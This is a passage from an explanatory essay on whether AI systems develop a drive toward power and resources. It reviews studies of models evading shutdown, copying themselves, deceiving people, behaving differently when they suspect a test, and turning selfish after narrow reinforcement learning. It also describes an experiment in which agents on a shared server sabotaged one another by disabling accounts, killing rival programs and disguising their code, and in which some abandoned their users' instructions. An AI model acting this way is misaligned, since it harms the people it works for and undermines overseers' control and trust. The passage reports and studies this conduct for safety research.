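Models may also suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose realistic, low-stakes tasks partly because earlier work had found that models can behave differently when they notice an evaluation. Suspicion could bias the results either way, since a model might behave better if it expects someone to check, or worse if it thinks nothing is real.

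### Does training create the drive?

If resource-seeking follows from pursuing goals well, training a model to pursue goals should make it seek resources more. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

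InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often. The tasks test for behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying themselves and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

| Stage of training | Tasks showing instrumental behaviour, out of 76 |
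|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 |

The number rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting value. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 17 tasks, down from 27. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself. These results are evidence against the view that any training towards a goal strengthens the drive.

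The evidence is limited, though. It comes from one family of models, and the tasks test what a model writes more than what it does. None of the six kinds of task specifically tests acquiring resources. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final answers but on only 55% of those at the peak, so the size of the early rise is uncertain.

A different reward can have the opposite effect. In Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans's *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, a model was rewarded for its score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. It also became more selfish in other tests, including one in which it divided a sum with someone who had no say. Together, the two studies suggest that the behaviour a reward encourages matters more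 than whether a reward is used at all.

### Three orders for one server

The sharpest conflict in these experiments came from incompatible orders. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, copies of every model tested assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

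This is the best evidence here that conflict can arise from ordinary goals, because nobody had told the agents to fight. They mistook conflicting orders for hostility, as two frightened civilisations might. Outcomes varied widely between models. Across 120 runs with each model, most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce.

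The program was hard to divide, so some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would win. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour it. After it won, the losers kept the agreement, even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions. In Powell's analysis, the losers of such a contest have a reason to resume fighting, but these agents didn't do so.

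Greater skill didn't simply make the agents more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before negotiating, though in some runs they then restored access. An agent that has shut out all its rivals has something like a decisive advantage on that one server, so it is mildly encouraging that some agents gave this up. But the rivals were copies of the same model, and the agents could still ask a human to settle the dispute.

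Tarsney expects the pull of power to be strongest when an agent has a decisive advantage over people, and none of these agents had one. Weak agents, like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, may behave well in most tests whether or not stronger ones would. Cases where weak agents sabotage or rob one another are more informative than cases where they behave well, because they do it without the advantage that would make it safe.
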